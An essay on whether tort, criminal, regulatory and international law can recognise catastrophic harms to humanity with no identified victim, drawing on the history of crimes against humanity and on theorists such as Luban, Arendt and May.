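# Can the law recognise a catastrophic harm to humanity that has no identified victim?

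## What it means for a harm to count in law

Legal responsibility usually starts with a person who got hurt. If a driver knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver for damages, and a prosecutor may bring a criminal charge if the driver was drunk. Some of the largest harms people can cause don't fit this pattern well. A company or a government might endanger the entire human species and escape disaster by luck. It might poison a great many people so slightly that no doctor could say which deaths it caused, or do damage that will reach only people who do not yet exist. Even crimes against humanity ordinarily consist of acts such as murder and torture against people whom a prosecutor can identify. Whether courts and prosecutors can act on a harm to humanity without an identifiable victim depends on the branch of law.

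### Whose interest, who may sue, what follows

A harm is legally cognisable when a court or prosecutor can act on it because the law gives someone a claim, makes the harm an offence, or grants a power to deal with it. The size of the harm does not settle this. Johnson, in *Existence of an Injury*, gives the example of a stranger who walks across someone's land and leaves. The owner can sue for trespass without having lost anything. Someone who suffers a far more serious injury may have no case.

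A person can have a real injury and still be the wrong person to ask a court for a particular order, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Linda R. S. v. Richard D* (1973) shows. Texas made it a crime for parents to neglect the support of their children, but the state courts had read the statute to cover only parents of legitimate children. A mother asked a federal court to stop the district attorney from refusing, on that ground, to prosecute her child's father, who paid nothing. The majority accepted that she had suffered an injury but held that she could not sue. A conviction would have put the father in jail without necessarily producing any money, and a private citizen has no "judicially cognizable interest" in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. Justice White objected in dissent that if a state punished only the murder of white people, Black citizens would surely have enough of an interest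 to sue.

Whether a harm counts in law can be split into three questions: whose interest the law protects, who may bring the matter to court, and what the court can order. The U.S. Supreme Court took them in much the same order in *Davis v. Passman* (1979). Congressman Otto Passman had dismissed an aide, Shirley Davis, after writing to her that the job had to go to a man. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protected her against illegal discrimination but held that she had no right of her own to sue over it. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Davis had a protected right, that she belonged to the class of people who may ask a court to enforce it, and that money was a suitable remedy because Passman had left Congress and could not give her the job back. The judgment concerns one employee and one constitutional right, not a catastrophe, but the same three questions can be asked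 about a catastrophic harm.

A case can fail on any one of the three questions. *Standing and Spending* (2013) quotes a passage on administrative law about a local authority that improperly grants planning permission. The authority wrongs the public interest but nobody in particular, and if nobody has standing (the right of a particular claimant to bring a particular claim), it can ignore the law with impunity. In that example, the answer to the first question is the public, but the second has no answer, so the third never comes up.

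### Tort, crime, regulation and state responsibility

Tort is the law of civil wrongs, in which one party sues another, normally for money. *Torts and the Protection of "Legally Recognized" Interests* describes it as defining which interests the courts will recognise, what care others owe them, and whether they are protected by compensation, restitution or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The central wrong in tort is negligence. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, break it into four elements: a duty of care towards the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Damage is the loss the claimant has to prove. Causation means, roughly, that the loss would not have happened without the breach and is not too remote from it. French and German law arrange liability for fault differently, but they also treat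 harm as a key element.

In return for these burdens, the claimant controls whether the case goes to court. Open Casebook's *Introduction* to tort law stresses that a private citizen can make an alleged wrongdoer answer in court without waiting for an official to decide that the case deserves scarce public resources, and without a statute that defines the wrong in advance.

Criminal law takes that control away from the injured person. The state prosecutes, and Simons (2008), in *The Crime/Tort Distinction*, notes that the victim's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient. An offence has two kinds of element. The actus reus is the outward part: an act or omission, its circumstances and, for some offences, a result. The mens rea is the state of mind the offence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of English theft, where taking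 another person's property counts only if the taker acts dishonestly and intends the owner to lose it permanently. A person intends a result when bringing it about is one of their reasons for acting, and is reckless about it when they know there is a risk of it and have no justification for running that risk.

The two branches also differ in what they do to the defendant. Damages are meant to repair the claimant's loss, and the encyclopedia notes that they could in principle succeed even if the defendant ended up no worse off. Punishment fails unless it leaves the offender worse off. Simons compares three car accidents with identical injuries: one caused by a manufacturer whose careful process let one faulty car through, one by a driver who glanced away for a moment, and one by a driver who overtook dangerously on a busy highway. All three pay the same damages, but criminal law grades punishment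 by the offender's state of mind, from strict liability (which needs no fault) through negligence, recklessness and knowledge to purpose.

Regulation mostly works before anyone gets hurt. A legislature gives an agency power over an activity, and the agency can demand a licence, inspect, order a stop or impose a fine. Regulation overlaps with criminal law, because many legislatures make it an offence to break a safety rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions rules that protect the health and safety of the public at large, and the argument that heavy fines on corporations may be justified in this area even without proof of blame.

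The law of state responsibility deals with wrongs by states. Its standard text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles from the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The definition does not mention damage. The Commission explains in its commentary that some obligations are breached only if another state suffers damage, but that this depends on the content of the obligation and no general rule requires it.

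| Branch | Whose interest does the law protect? | Who may bring the matter? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | A particular person's body, property or other recognised interest | That person, who may also choose not to sue | Compensation; sometimes an injunction or punitive damages |
| Criminal law | Individuals, and also common goods such as public safety | State prosecutors, with or without the victim's consent | Punishment, such as a fine or prison |
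| Regulation | The public at large | The agency that the legislature has empowered | Licence conditions, stop orders, fines |
| State responsibility | A state, a group of states, or the international community as a whole | An injured state; for some collective obligations, other states too | An end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, reparation |

Of the areas of law in the table, only tort usually requires a particular person to bring a claim for a loss. Trespass to land is a tort that can be claimed without a loss, but someone must still own the land.

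### Four ways to have no identified victim

The phrase "no identified victim" covers situations that have little in common legally. Four test cases keep them apart.

In the near miss, a developer of some dangerous technology knowingly runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone, and nothing happens. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is some 800,000 deaths, but negligence liability depends on the actual toll, which is zero. American courts have likewise said that speeding is wrongful but not a tort if the driver injures nobody. The Supreme Court applied the rule to Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. Because he had no symptoms, it refused him damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of medical checks. Adar and Perry think this is unfair and propose to make creating an unreasonable, foreseeable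 risk a wrong in itself, though they concede that the convention they are attacking is almost universal.

Under that convention, negligence law provides no remedy before an extinction, and nobody would be left to claim afterwards. Insurance does not solve this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on advanced AI, takes it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover a literally existential risk, although it suggests that measures against smaller catastrophes may also reduce the largest one. Criminal law is better suited to the case, because the developer knew of the risk and was reckless if nothing justified taking it. In international law, the answer depends on how the duty is worded. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state with a duty to prevent a given event breaches it only if the event occurs, so a near miss is not a breach. But a state with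 a duty to take particular precautions breaches it by failing to take them, even if no accident follows.

In the untraceable deaths case, a release of some substance or organism kills about a million people over several decades, and nobody can tie any single death to it. There is clearly damage, but the claimant cannot prove causation. Suppose the release causes a common cancer, and 19 million people would have died of that cancer anyway. Statisticians can then be confident about the extra million deaths, but the chance that the release caused any given death is only one in twenty. A civil court normally requires the link to be more likely than not, and a criminal court requires far stronger proof.

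The same problem arises for an offence whose definition includes a death. Causing death by dangerous driving, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, requires both dangerous driving and a death that the driving caused. Simons lists some limited contexts in which tort law can be said to compensate for risk alone, such as a patient's lost chance of recovery after a late diagnosis. But that patient can identify the doctor's error and the illness, while a family in the cancer example could not tell whether the release had affected them at all.

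In the delayed harm, an act that is harmless to everyone alive makes the Earth uninhabitable in 200 years. Damage and causation may both be provable in principle, if the physics is good enough. But at the moment of the act, nobody who will suffer from it exists to bring a claim. By the time such people exist, the person responsible is long dead and the company has probably dissolved. To prevent the act, a court would have to grant an injunction now, at the request of someone the act does not threaten.

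In the loss of self-government, nobody dies, but humans permanently lose control of their common affairs to a machine, a small group or an arrangement that nobody can undo. A census could identify every victim, but none has lost more than any other, and the loss does not resemble the injuries to body and property with which tort mostly deals. National criminal codes protect constitutions through offences such as treason, but those offences cover the government of one state, and humankind as a whole has no government to overthrow. The third question is also difficult here, because if the loss is permanent, a court cannot order anyone to restore what was lost, and it may no longer have the power to order anything.

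### Crimes that need no injured person

Criminal law does not depend on a victim's complaint, and many offences do not require an injured person either. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury even if the jury does not believe the lie. A counterfeiter is guilty before any shopkeeper accepts a note. Police can arrest a drunk driver on an empty road. Each of these offences protects something people share, such as honest trials, sound money or safe roads, and the prosecutor has to prove only the conduct and any required state of mind. Simons lists dangerous acts that have not yet caused harm among the things that criminal law punishes and tort law mostly does not.

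These offences differ from what lawyers usually call victimless crimes. Simons uses that term for gambling, prostitution and drug distribution, where both parties to the transaction consent. Nobody consented to the near miss, so the objection that the state should leave willing adults alone does not apply to it.

Theorists disagree about why the state may prosecute when no one complains. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the legal philosopher Antony Duff, a criminal trial calls the wrongdoer to answer to the community as a whole, while a civil trial deals with what he or she owes to particular people. If that is right, the same theory can cover an offence against all of humanity, provided there is a community wide enough to demand the answer. Critics reply that in robbery or rape the criminal law acts on behalf of the person robbed or raped, and that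 the state runs the case for practical reasons, since victims may be too frightened to accuse or too angry to be fair. That account explains ordinary crimes well, but it is less helpful for perjury or counterfeiting, which may have no individual victim. The four test cases are more like these crimes than like robbery or rape.

So only some legal principles require a victim, and their requirements differ between branches of law. Negligence requires a claimant who has suffered damage. The rules of standing usually require a claimant with a personal stake, which no one has to a special degree when the danger is to everyone. The harm principle, the view that conduct may be made criminal only if it harms or risks harming others, limits what a legislature ought to punish. The common version covers conduct that unreasonably risks harm. The near miss easily meets that test, but the delayed harm raises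 the question of whether people who do not exist yet are among the "others".

A simpler obstacle is that criminal law is statutory, as Simons observes, and common-law crimes are largely defunct. A prosecutor cannot charge the developer in the near miss, however reckless, unless a statute or treaty defines an offence whose wording covers the act.

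## Three meanings of humanity: humaneness, humanness and humankind

The crime against humanity is the existing offence whose name seems to fit the near miss best. Whether the offence itself fits depends on what "humanity" means, and the lawyers who put the phrase into international law left the word undefined. Writers on the subject mostly choose between three readings, although the philosopher Christopher Macleod counts seven. Humaneness is compassion towards others, the quality a cruel act lacks. Humanness is the quality or status of being human, which an offender can violate in a person. Humankind is all human beings taken together. The choice of reading affects whether a crime against humanity needs a victim.

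### From the Hague to Nuremberg

The phrase grew out of the "laws of humanity", which the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens put into the preamble of the 1899 Hague convention on land warfare. Governments repeated the passage in 1907, and lawyers call it the Martens clause. Where the written rules of war do not cover a situation, the clause places the people caught up in it under the protection of custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Martens never explained what the laws of humanity were. In *Humanness as a Protected Legal Interest of Crimes Against Humanity*, Atadjanov (2019) offers a working definition of them as unwritten rules or considerations of active goodwill that recognise the human status of other people. This definition combines two of the meanings, because goodwill belongs to humaneness and human status belongs to humanness.

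In 1915, while the Ottoman government was deporting and killing its Armenian subjects, France, Britain and Russia denounced the "new crimes of Turkey against humanity and civilization". They announced that they would hold the members of that government personally responsible, but never carried out the threat. *The Concept of Humanity in International Criminal Law* (Atadjanov, 2022) describes the declaration as the first official use of the concept at the international level and the recognition of a crime that nobody had yet codified.

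In 1919, the Paris peace conference set up a commission on responsibility for the war. Most of its members wanted to prosecute people from the enemy countries for offences against the laws and customs of war "or the laws of humanity". The American members objected to including the laws of humanity. They argued that the laws and customs of war were "a standard certain", which a judge could find in books of authority and in the practice of nations, whereas the laws of humanity "vary with the individual" and had no place in a court, least of all a criminal one. The Treaty of Versailles omitted the expression. The Treaty of Sèvres with Turkey included it but never came into force. Luban (2004), in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, notes that some Latin American penal codes, including Costa Rica's and Venezuela's, adopted the term "crimes against humanity" in the 1920s, but it had no such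 place in international law.

The Americans had a point, because people who face prison are entitled to know beforehand what the law forbids, and they cannot know this if the offence is against humanity at large and has no list of forbidden acts. Atadjanov regrets that the objection slowed the law's development, but he concludes that the laws of humanity have never become an independent legal rule. A prosecutor could not rely on them today against the developer in the near miss.

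In 1945 the drafters of the Nuremberg Charter, which set up the tribunal for the major German war criminals, dealt with the difficulty by listing acts that counted as crimes against humanity. Article 6(c) covers murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and "other inhumane acts" against any civilian population. It also covers persecution on political, racial or religious grounds, if connected with another crime that the tribunal can try. The drafters added crimes against humanity because the existing law of war crimes protected only foreign civilians, and Germany had also murdered its own civilians. The article covers acts "before or during the war", but the judges declined jurisdiction over what the Nazis had done to German Jews before the war crimes and the crimes against peace began. Every act on the list is something one group of people does to another.

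No record explains why the drafters chose the name "crimes against humanity". Luban reports that Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, chose it after consulting the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, and that the two men decided to leave their discussions unrecorded. Luban suspects that Jackson saw no reason to invoke a precedent that his own government had attacked in 1919, but this is an inference from the lack of a record. Without a record of what the drafters intended, nobody can use their intentions to settle the meaning of "humanity", so the case for each reading has to rest on the wording, later usage and what would make sense of the crime.

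### Humaneness and the offender's attitude

Compassion has long been one meaning of "humanity". Atadjanov thinks "humaneness" is the best translation of *ren*, the Confucian word for the good feeling a virtuous person has when acting for others. Kindness was also part of what Cicero meant by *humanitas*. The law of armed conflict uses the word in much the same way when it requires humane treatment for everyone. The Nuremberg Charter also gives this reading some textual support, since the open-ended category in Article 6(c) consists of "inhumane" acts.

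The German term for crimes against humanity, *Verbrechen gegen die Menschlichkeit*, also uses a word that usually suggests kindness or humane conduct. The German word for humankind is *Menschheit*. Hannah Arendt criticised the term in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of European Jews to the death camps. She thought it grossly understated mass murder by reducing it to a lack of kindness. The usual Russian term, *prestupleniya protiv chelovechnosti*, has the same problem because it means crimes against humaneness.

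Luban sets this sense aside because a lack of compassion hardly distinguishes the crimes from many others, though he accepts that it sometimes comes up when people dwell on how merciless they are. A mugger who kicks a man on the ground also shows no compassion, but nobody thinks the case belongs before an international tribunal.

Other lawyers want humaneness to remain part of what "humanity" means. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, drawing on Cicero, argued in 1947 that crimes against humanity include cruelty to human existence, the destruction of culture and the dishonouring of human dignity. Two judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in the Erdemović case that such crimes attack "the very notion of humaneness". *The Humaneness-side of Humanity* (2013), an Opinio Juris blog post on the International Criminal Court's Kenya case, accepts that Judge Kaul's concern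 for state sovereignty is still valid but finds his view outdated because it pays too little attention to humaneness.

In the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, a chamber of the International Criminal Court held that "other inhumane acts" is a stricter category in the court's statute than at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and not a catch-all. The chamber wanted to interpret the category mainly from its wording. Kuschnik (2010), in *Humaneness, Humankind and Crimes against Humanity*, argues from the vagueness of the word "humanity" and the provision's historical and linguistic roots that it should be read broadly, so that a serious injury to human dignity counts as an inhumane act and therefore as a crime against humanity.

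That reading would bring more conduct within the law, but it also brings back the American objection of 1919. Sergey Sayapin, in his foreword to Atadjanov's 2019 book, accepts that an open-ended category is useful but finds even its present wording in the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, too vague for a criminal rule. Atadjanov agrees that crimes against humanity attack humaneness, but he denies that humaneness alone explains what is wrong with them, and he accuses Kuschnik of blending humaneness and humanness into a single idea. This seems a fair use of Luban's point about ordinary crimes. If many crimes lack compassion, a lack of compassion can't by itself define crimes against humanity, though it may be part of the definition.

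An attitude can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, so a standard of humaneness could apply without an identified victim. But in three of the four test cases, it may fail to condemn the people responsible. The developer in the near miss may sincerely hope to cure diseases and believe that this justifies the risk, which may be reckless but isn't cruel. A company whose product causes a million untraceable deaths may have been only careless. The loss of self-government could even result from kindness, if a small group took permanent control to save people from their own mistakes. Humaneness works better for the delayed harm, where someone knowingly ruins the Earth for people two centuries away, provided that compassion is owed to people who do not exist yet.

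Someone who defends the humaneness reading could answer that anyone who recklessly risks eight billion lives fails to show goodwill, whatever the motive. But then humaneness means little more than proper regard for other people's safety. Every reckless driver lacks that, so Luban's objection applies again.

### Humanness as the value under attack

Luban finds an argument for reading "humanity" as humanness in how the Nuremberg Charter names its offences. Besides war crimes, Article 6 contains two new categories, crimes against peace and crimes against humanity. A war of aggression is a crime against peace because it attacks the value of peace. If "crimes against humanity" works the same way, "humanity" also refers to a value, the quality of being human, and not to a set of people. The law already classifies many offences by the value they injure, such as crimes against property, public order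 or morals, and crimes against humanness would be another such category.

The parallel is suggestive but proves little. Nobody recorded whether the drafters intended it, and another traditional heading, crimes against persons, can just as easily refer to the people who suffer the crime. Mary Ann Glendon, whom Luban quotes, explains the same pair of names differently, with aggressive war as a crime against international society and the extermination or enslavement of civilians as a crime against humanity. Luban takes her to mean humankind, since she sets humanity beside another body of interested parties, the society of states.

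What people at Nuremberg and soon afterwards said about the crimes is better evidence. François de Menthon, the French prosecutor, spoke of crimes against "the human status". Arendt adopted his phrase and developed it, arguing that genocide attacks human diversity, without which the word "mankind" would have no meaning. She is referring here to a characteristic that people have.

Luban thinks the crimes violate a different characteristic, our nature as political animals. People have to live in societies, societies need political organisation, and the organisation can turn on the people it is supposed to protect, which Luban calls "politics gone cancerous". He derives this view from the statutes, which, as he reads them, all punish atrocities and severe persecution that a state or state-like organisation inflicts on civilians according to a plan. Such a body typically attacks people under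 its own control.

Atadjanov prefers a wider concept, humanness, which he defines by five elements: freedom, human dignity, a civilised attitude, humaneness and reason. He maintains that ordinary crimes may encroach on one or more of these, but crimes against humanity breach all five because they aim to deprive the victims of their status as human beings. He argues that humanness is therefore the protected legal interest, meaning the good that the prohibition of these crimes exists to protect. German criminal lawyers call such a good a *Rechtsgut*, and under the classical version of their theory, a criminal statute that protects none is illegitimate on its face.

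Atadjanov uses a definition by the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin to show that humanness qualifies as a legal good. Under this definition, legal goods are the conditions or purposes required for the free development of the individual, the realisation of fundamental rights, and a working state system based on both. Atadjanov argues that individuals cannot develop freely without freedom, which is an element of humanness, and that fundamental rights exist to protect dignity, which is another element. Atadjanov concludes that a state that serves free development and fundamental rights must also protect humanness.

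This argument supports less than he claims. It gives good grounds for protecting freedom and dignity, which few people would dispute, but not for treating all five elements together as a further good that the law must protect. Two of them, civilised attitude and humaneness, seem to describe the offender more than the victim. Some crimes against humanity also probably don't breach all five. A government could deport a population in an orderly way, with food and medical care, and still commit a crime against humanity.

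The theory of legal goods may be more useful for the question of victims than the particular good that Atadjanov defends. A lawyer who applies the theory asks what an offence protects before asking who was hurt, and can therefore explain why perjury and counterfeiting are crimes without looking for an injured person. Staying alive is plainly a condition of anyone's free development, so it counts as a legal good under Roxin's definition. That is enough for a legislature to make it a crime to put everyone's life at risk, and it could do so without first deciding what humanness is.

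Humanness is hard to separate from victims. In every attack on humanness that Menthon, Arendt, Luban and Atadjanov consider, particular people lose their lives, their freedom, their dignity or their place in a community. In the near miss, nobody loses any of these. If the developer insults everyone's dignity by risking their lives, then a drunk driver does the same to every pedestrian on the street, and the idea no longer distinguishes the gravest crimes from lesser ones.

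The untraceable deaths have victims, and an offender can violate their humanness even if nobody knows their names. But a cancer death caused by pollution, like a death in a road accident, is not obviously an attack on someone's status as a human being. In the case of the delayed harm, nobody yet exists whose status the act could violate. Arendt's version might cover that case, because an act that ends the species also ends human diversity, although she was writing about a genocide in which millions of people had already died.

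The loss of self-government fits the humanness meaning best. Freedom is first on Atadjanov's list, and people who have permanently lost control of their common affairs have lost much of what makes them political animals in Luban's sense. The existing crime would still be a poor fit, because Luban's theory explains statutes against atrocities and persecution, and a bloodless takeover might involve neither.

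### Humankind as the party in interest

Humankind is the most familiar meaning of "humanity". *Power of humanity* (2019), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the biological species first among the word's senses and equates it with humankind. *Deciding what is humane* distinguishes humaneness, by which people judge acts as humane or inhumane, from humankind, which describes the group of people who make up the human race. International law can be called humanity's law in this second sense because the human race is the widest community it serves.

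In Luban's view, the word "against" in "crime against humanity" identifies the party in interest, meaning whoever has a recognised stake in seeing a wrong answered, even if someone else was injured. In his example, if you punch someone in the nose, that person can sue you for damages in a case named after the two of you. The state can also prosecute you for assault, in a case named *State v. You* or *People v. You*, even if you settle the lawsuit, because the community has its own interest in punishing violence. A crime against humanity would similarly add humankind as an interested party, and its interest might differ from that of the victims.

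Arendt also used "humanity" in this sense when she discussed who should have tried Eichmann. She called the extermination of the Jews a crime against humanity "perpetrated upon the body of the Jewish people". She argued that a Jewish court could rightly judge it as a crime against Jews, but that as a crime against humanity it needed an international tribunal. Luban thinks that any properly constituted court, national or international, may try such crimes if it meets basic standards of fairness. He bases this on an interest that belongs to every person and not only to states. He admits that this interest alone would let anyone punish the offender, so he proposes that people delegate the power to official courts.

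Arendt and Luban disagree about the court, but both start from a crime with victims. Arendt describes humankind as wronged through the bodies of particular people. Luban likewise explains the difference between torts and crimes using wrongs that fall on "equally determinate victims", to which the community adds an interest of its own. Treating humankind as the party in interest therefore helps answer who may bring a case, but it does not establish that there is a case when nobody has been hurt. It does not rule one out either, since the state can also prosecute someone who throws a punch and misses.

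For Luban, a crime against humanity must both violate humanness and offend against humankind. All human beings arguably share an interest in preventing grave environmental destruction, and he thinks this interest may well justify making it an international crime, but the value it harms is not, strictly speaking, human. An especially sadistic murder may degrade the victim's humanity without affecting the interests of the human race.

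The near miss resembles the environmental example. Everyone alive has a stake in stopping the developer. Luban's argument for a universal interest supports this, because it rests on a shared danger rather than an injury everyone has suffered. He argues that everyone lives under political institutions that could one day turn on them, so everyone has an interest in repressing crimes in which institutions turn on people. A danger of extinction is shared at least as widely. The near miss therefore easily meets his second condition, but it meets the first only if a mere risk can violate humanness.

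The untraceable deaths also concern people well beyond the families affected, at least if the substance crosses borders, and humankind's interest in preventing them does not depend on knowing which deaths the release caused. In the case of delayed harm, whether the act injures humankind depends on who belongs to it. Luban describes humankind as the set of individual human beings. The act injures no one alive now, so it can injure members of that set only if the set includes people who will live later, and it may injure a great many of them. The loss of self-government deprives every living person of the same thing, so the people injured are also the party in interest.

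Antaki, who also works from Arendt, sees reducing a person to a specimen of the species as part of the evil of crimes against humanity. A law that treated people as valuable only as members of the species would come uncomfortably close to that reduction. This is one reason not to drop humanness from the definition to make room for extinction risks.

On Luban's analysis, an act that endangers everyone might deserve to be an international crime without being a crime against humanity. It would need its own definition, and the drafters would have to decide whether humankind can itself be the victim or only has an interest in the matter.

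## Whether humankind can itself be the victim of a crime

The best-known judicial statement that humankind can be a victim comes from *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), in which three judges sentenced a soldier who had taken part in the Srebrenica massacre. The judges sat on the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up to try crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. They wrote that the concept of "humanity as victim" essentially characterises a crime against humanity. If that is literally true, a crime might have a victim even when no individual suffers, and the near miss would look much more like an ordinary case.

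### What the statement did in the Erdemović case

On 16 July 1995, buses brought unarmed Muslim men to a farm near Pilica in Bosnia. Military police led them in groups of ten to a field, where a firing squad that included Dražen Erdemović shot them. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li*, written on the later appeal, Li (1997) put the number Erdemović killed at 70 to 100. Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. He added that when he refused to shoot, the others told him to line up with the prisoners and die too.

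The case already had many murdered men as victims, so the judges did not need humanity to be the victim. They invoked humanity for two other purposes, one of which was to answer the plea of duress. Military courts after the Second World War had accepted a threat as a complete defence only if the danger was immediate, there was no adequate escape, and the remedy was not disproportionate to the evil. A soldier who kills to save his own life can try to meet the last condition by arguing that his life is worth as much as his victim's. The judges answered that in a crime against humanity the two lives "are not fully equivalent", because the attack is on humanity as a whole and not only on the victim's body. They did not rule out the defence, but found that Erdemović had not proved the circumstances it required, and treated the threat as a possible reason for a lighter sentence.

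The other purpose was to set the scale of punishment. The judges refused to base the penalty for murder as a crime against humanity on the penalty for ordinary murder, because a prosecutor can prove murder without proving an assault on humanity. They sentenced Erdemović to ten years in prison, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*.

In both places, invoking humanity added weight to killings that were already crimes. Even that use did not last, although in 1997 a majority of the appeal judges still held that a crime against humanity is more serious than a war crime because it injures a broader interest. They sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood what he was pleading guilty to. Judge Li disagreed that crimes against humanity are more serious. He wrote that the harm to individuals and society was the same whatever the prosecutor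 called it, and that nobody could seriously rank Erdemović's crime above a war crime such as bombing an undefended town and killing a million civilians.

Three years later, in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (2000), the appeal judges adopted Li's conclusion. Tadić had argued that he should not get a longer sentence for the same acts merely because of their legal label, and the court agreed, with one judge dissenting on the point. In a separate opinion, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen explained that to punish a state's servants for atrocities against its own citizens, lawyers had to link those atrocities to the legitimate interests of the international community, and they found that link in the idea of an attack on humanity. The link explains why such acts became international crimes, but not how grave they are compared with other crimes.

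Shahabuddeen did accept that humankind is attacked in a sense, because it "cannot hold together" unless people meet certain standards. But every community depends on its members following important rules. If breaking one of them is enough to make the community a victim, then a burglar's town is a victim of the burglary, and "victim" loses most of its meaning.

### The argument from group interests

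Some philosophers mean more than this. They think that humankind can suffer a loss of its own, and their case has the following form:

1. Humankind is a group.
2. A group can have interests distinct from the interests of its members.
3. Some acts set back the interests that humankind has as a group.
4. Therefore, humankind can be wronged.

Humankind has no officers, rules or bank account, which are what make a chess club a body with interests of its own. In this respect it seems closer to red-haired people, who are a group but have no common affairs, and whom nobody regards as such a body. Yet many ethnic groups also have no officers or common funds, and the law against genocide protects their existence. Unlike red-haired people, they have a common life that one generation hands on to the next. Humankind has something like that too, though it is much looser.

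Macleod (2010), in *Towards a Philosophical Account of Crimes Against Humanity*, sorts existing definitions of the crime into two camps, according to whether they interpret "humanity" as humankind or as humanness (a distinction quoted in Santilli's 2011 conference paper, *Ontological Crimes Against Humanity*). Macleod argues that a good theory must make crimes against humanity different in kind from lesser crimes, and that only one camp can do so. He prefers to say that the crime hurts all of humanity, which he recommends regarding as one entity, a *grand-être* or great being. He says that a serious violation of this entity's interests damages it.

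Legislatures treat a company as a person because it is useful, without first settling whether companies exist apart from their shareholders. They could likewise decide to treat humankind as a victim. The International Criminal Court took a small step in that direction when it counted the international community among those harmed by the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu. But anyone who proposes this has to show what it would achieve that a law protecting individuals would not.

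Whether humankind can itself be a victim depends on whether it has an interest that its members do not. Survival is the most plausible candidate, because humankind could outlast everyone alive today. Suppose a chemical made every living person sterile but did no other damage. Each of them could live to an ordinary age, but the species would end with them. People would suffer, because many want children and because the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it. Those who believe in a group interest think humankind would suffer a further loss beyond these individual ones, while sceptics think there would be no further loss. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, in any realistic case, the individual losses are so large that no court would need to consider a further one.

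Arendt offers an interest that an offender can damage without ending the species. She regarded mass expulsion as an offence against the other nations that have to take in the refugees, but genocide as an attack on human diversity. That argument can support a collective interest as well as humanness, because only a population can be diverse, and it becomes less diverse if one of its peoples disappears.

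Two years later, Macleod (2012) took up a similar thought in *An Alternative Approach to the Harm of Genocide*. Arendt had praised the Eichmann court for not letting the basic character of the crime disappear "in a flood of atrocities", and Macleod asks what that character is. He locates the special evil of genocide in damage to humankind, whereas most theorists locate it in what genocide does to individuals or to the targeted group. He argues that this would explain why states have duties to prevent genocide that they have for few other crimes, and why the courts of any state may try it.

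The explanation fits these rules, but so do others. Any state may also try pirates, and the usual reason is that they operate on the high seas, where no state has territory. States may have agreed to prevent genocide because it kills so many people and because the government that should protect them is often the killer. Neither reason requires a great being. The diversity argument is also awkward when applied to extinction. It implies that destroying one people out of thousands injures humankind because a variety is lost, but the main objection to killing everyone is surely not that it reduces variety.

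An act that sets back humankind's interests does not necessarily wrong it. A shop that sells better bread sets back the interests of the bakery next door without wronging anyone. To show that a loss wrongs humankind, the argument must also show that humankind has a right against that loss. Individuals have rights not to be killed, and a treaty protects ethnic groups. Nobody has yet given humankind a comparable right, although a treaty could create one.

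The near miss raises a different difficulty, because the developer risked humankind's survival without harming that interest. Treating humankind as a single victim doesn't solve this, since the group is as unharmed as its eight billion members. A legislature can punish the developer for taking the risk, but it can do that whether or not groups have interests.

### May's international harm principle

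The philosopher Larry May came to the idea of harm to humanity by asking when an international court may try someone a state would normally try. His answer has two principles, which Geras describes in *Crimes Against Humanity*, a review of May's book of the same name. Under the security principle, a state that attacks its subjects' physical security or subsistence, or fails to protect them, loses its right to keep outsiders away. May thinks this is not enough to justify putting an individual on trial, because the defendant may lose years of liberty. He therefore adds the international harm principle, which requires that the crime also harm humanity or, as he mostly seems to mean, the international community.

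To count as harm to humanity under May's test, a crime must meet at least one of two conditions. Either the offender harms the victim because of the victim's membership in a group or another characteristic that is not individual, or a group such as a state takes part in the crime. May argues for the first condition on the grounds that an attacker who picks people by their religion or race ignores them as individuals and treats each as a stand-in for a larger part of the population. He also thinks that violence against groups is more likely to spread across borders.

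He draws an analogy with a club. If someone beats up members of a chess club because they belong to it, the other members have a reason to stay at home, and the club may have to close. An attack on a member in a quarrel over a parking space has nothing to do with the club. The analogy works well for a persecuted minority but less well for humankind, because the killers in a genocide choose their victims for being Tutsi or Jewish, not for being human. The people with most reason to be afraid are other Tutsi or other Jews.

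Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, two philosophers who defend international criminal law on other grounds, object that harm to the victims' humanity is not harm to humankind. Racist killers may deny that their victims are fully human, which is a terrible thing to do to them, but it does not follow that everyone else has been injured. Santilli makes much the same point about May's phrase "common humanity", which he thinks concerns the quality that makes someone human. The objection seems decisive against any argument that infers an injury to all people from the degradation of some. It does not affect May's claim that the violence may spread, because that claim is about consequences.

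That claim is hard to support with facts. Santilli accepts that wars spread and that crimes committed in them can threaten people elsewhere. But the current definition of crimes against humanity in the Rome Statute does not require a war, and it includes rape and torture, which need not threaten anyone abroad. He observes that other countries easily ignore atrocities in Burma or Sudan because they are remote. Geras likewise doubts that torture in Zimbabwe harms the population of Sweden.

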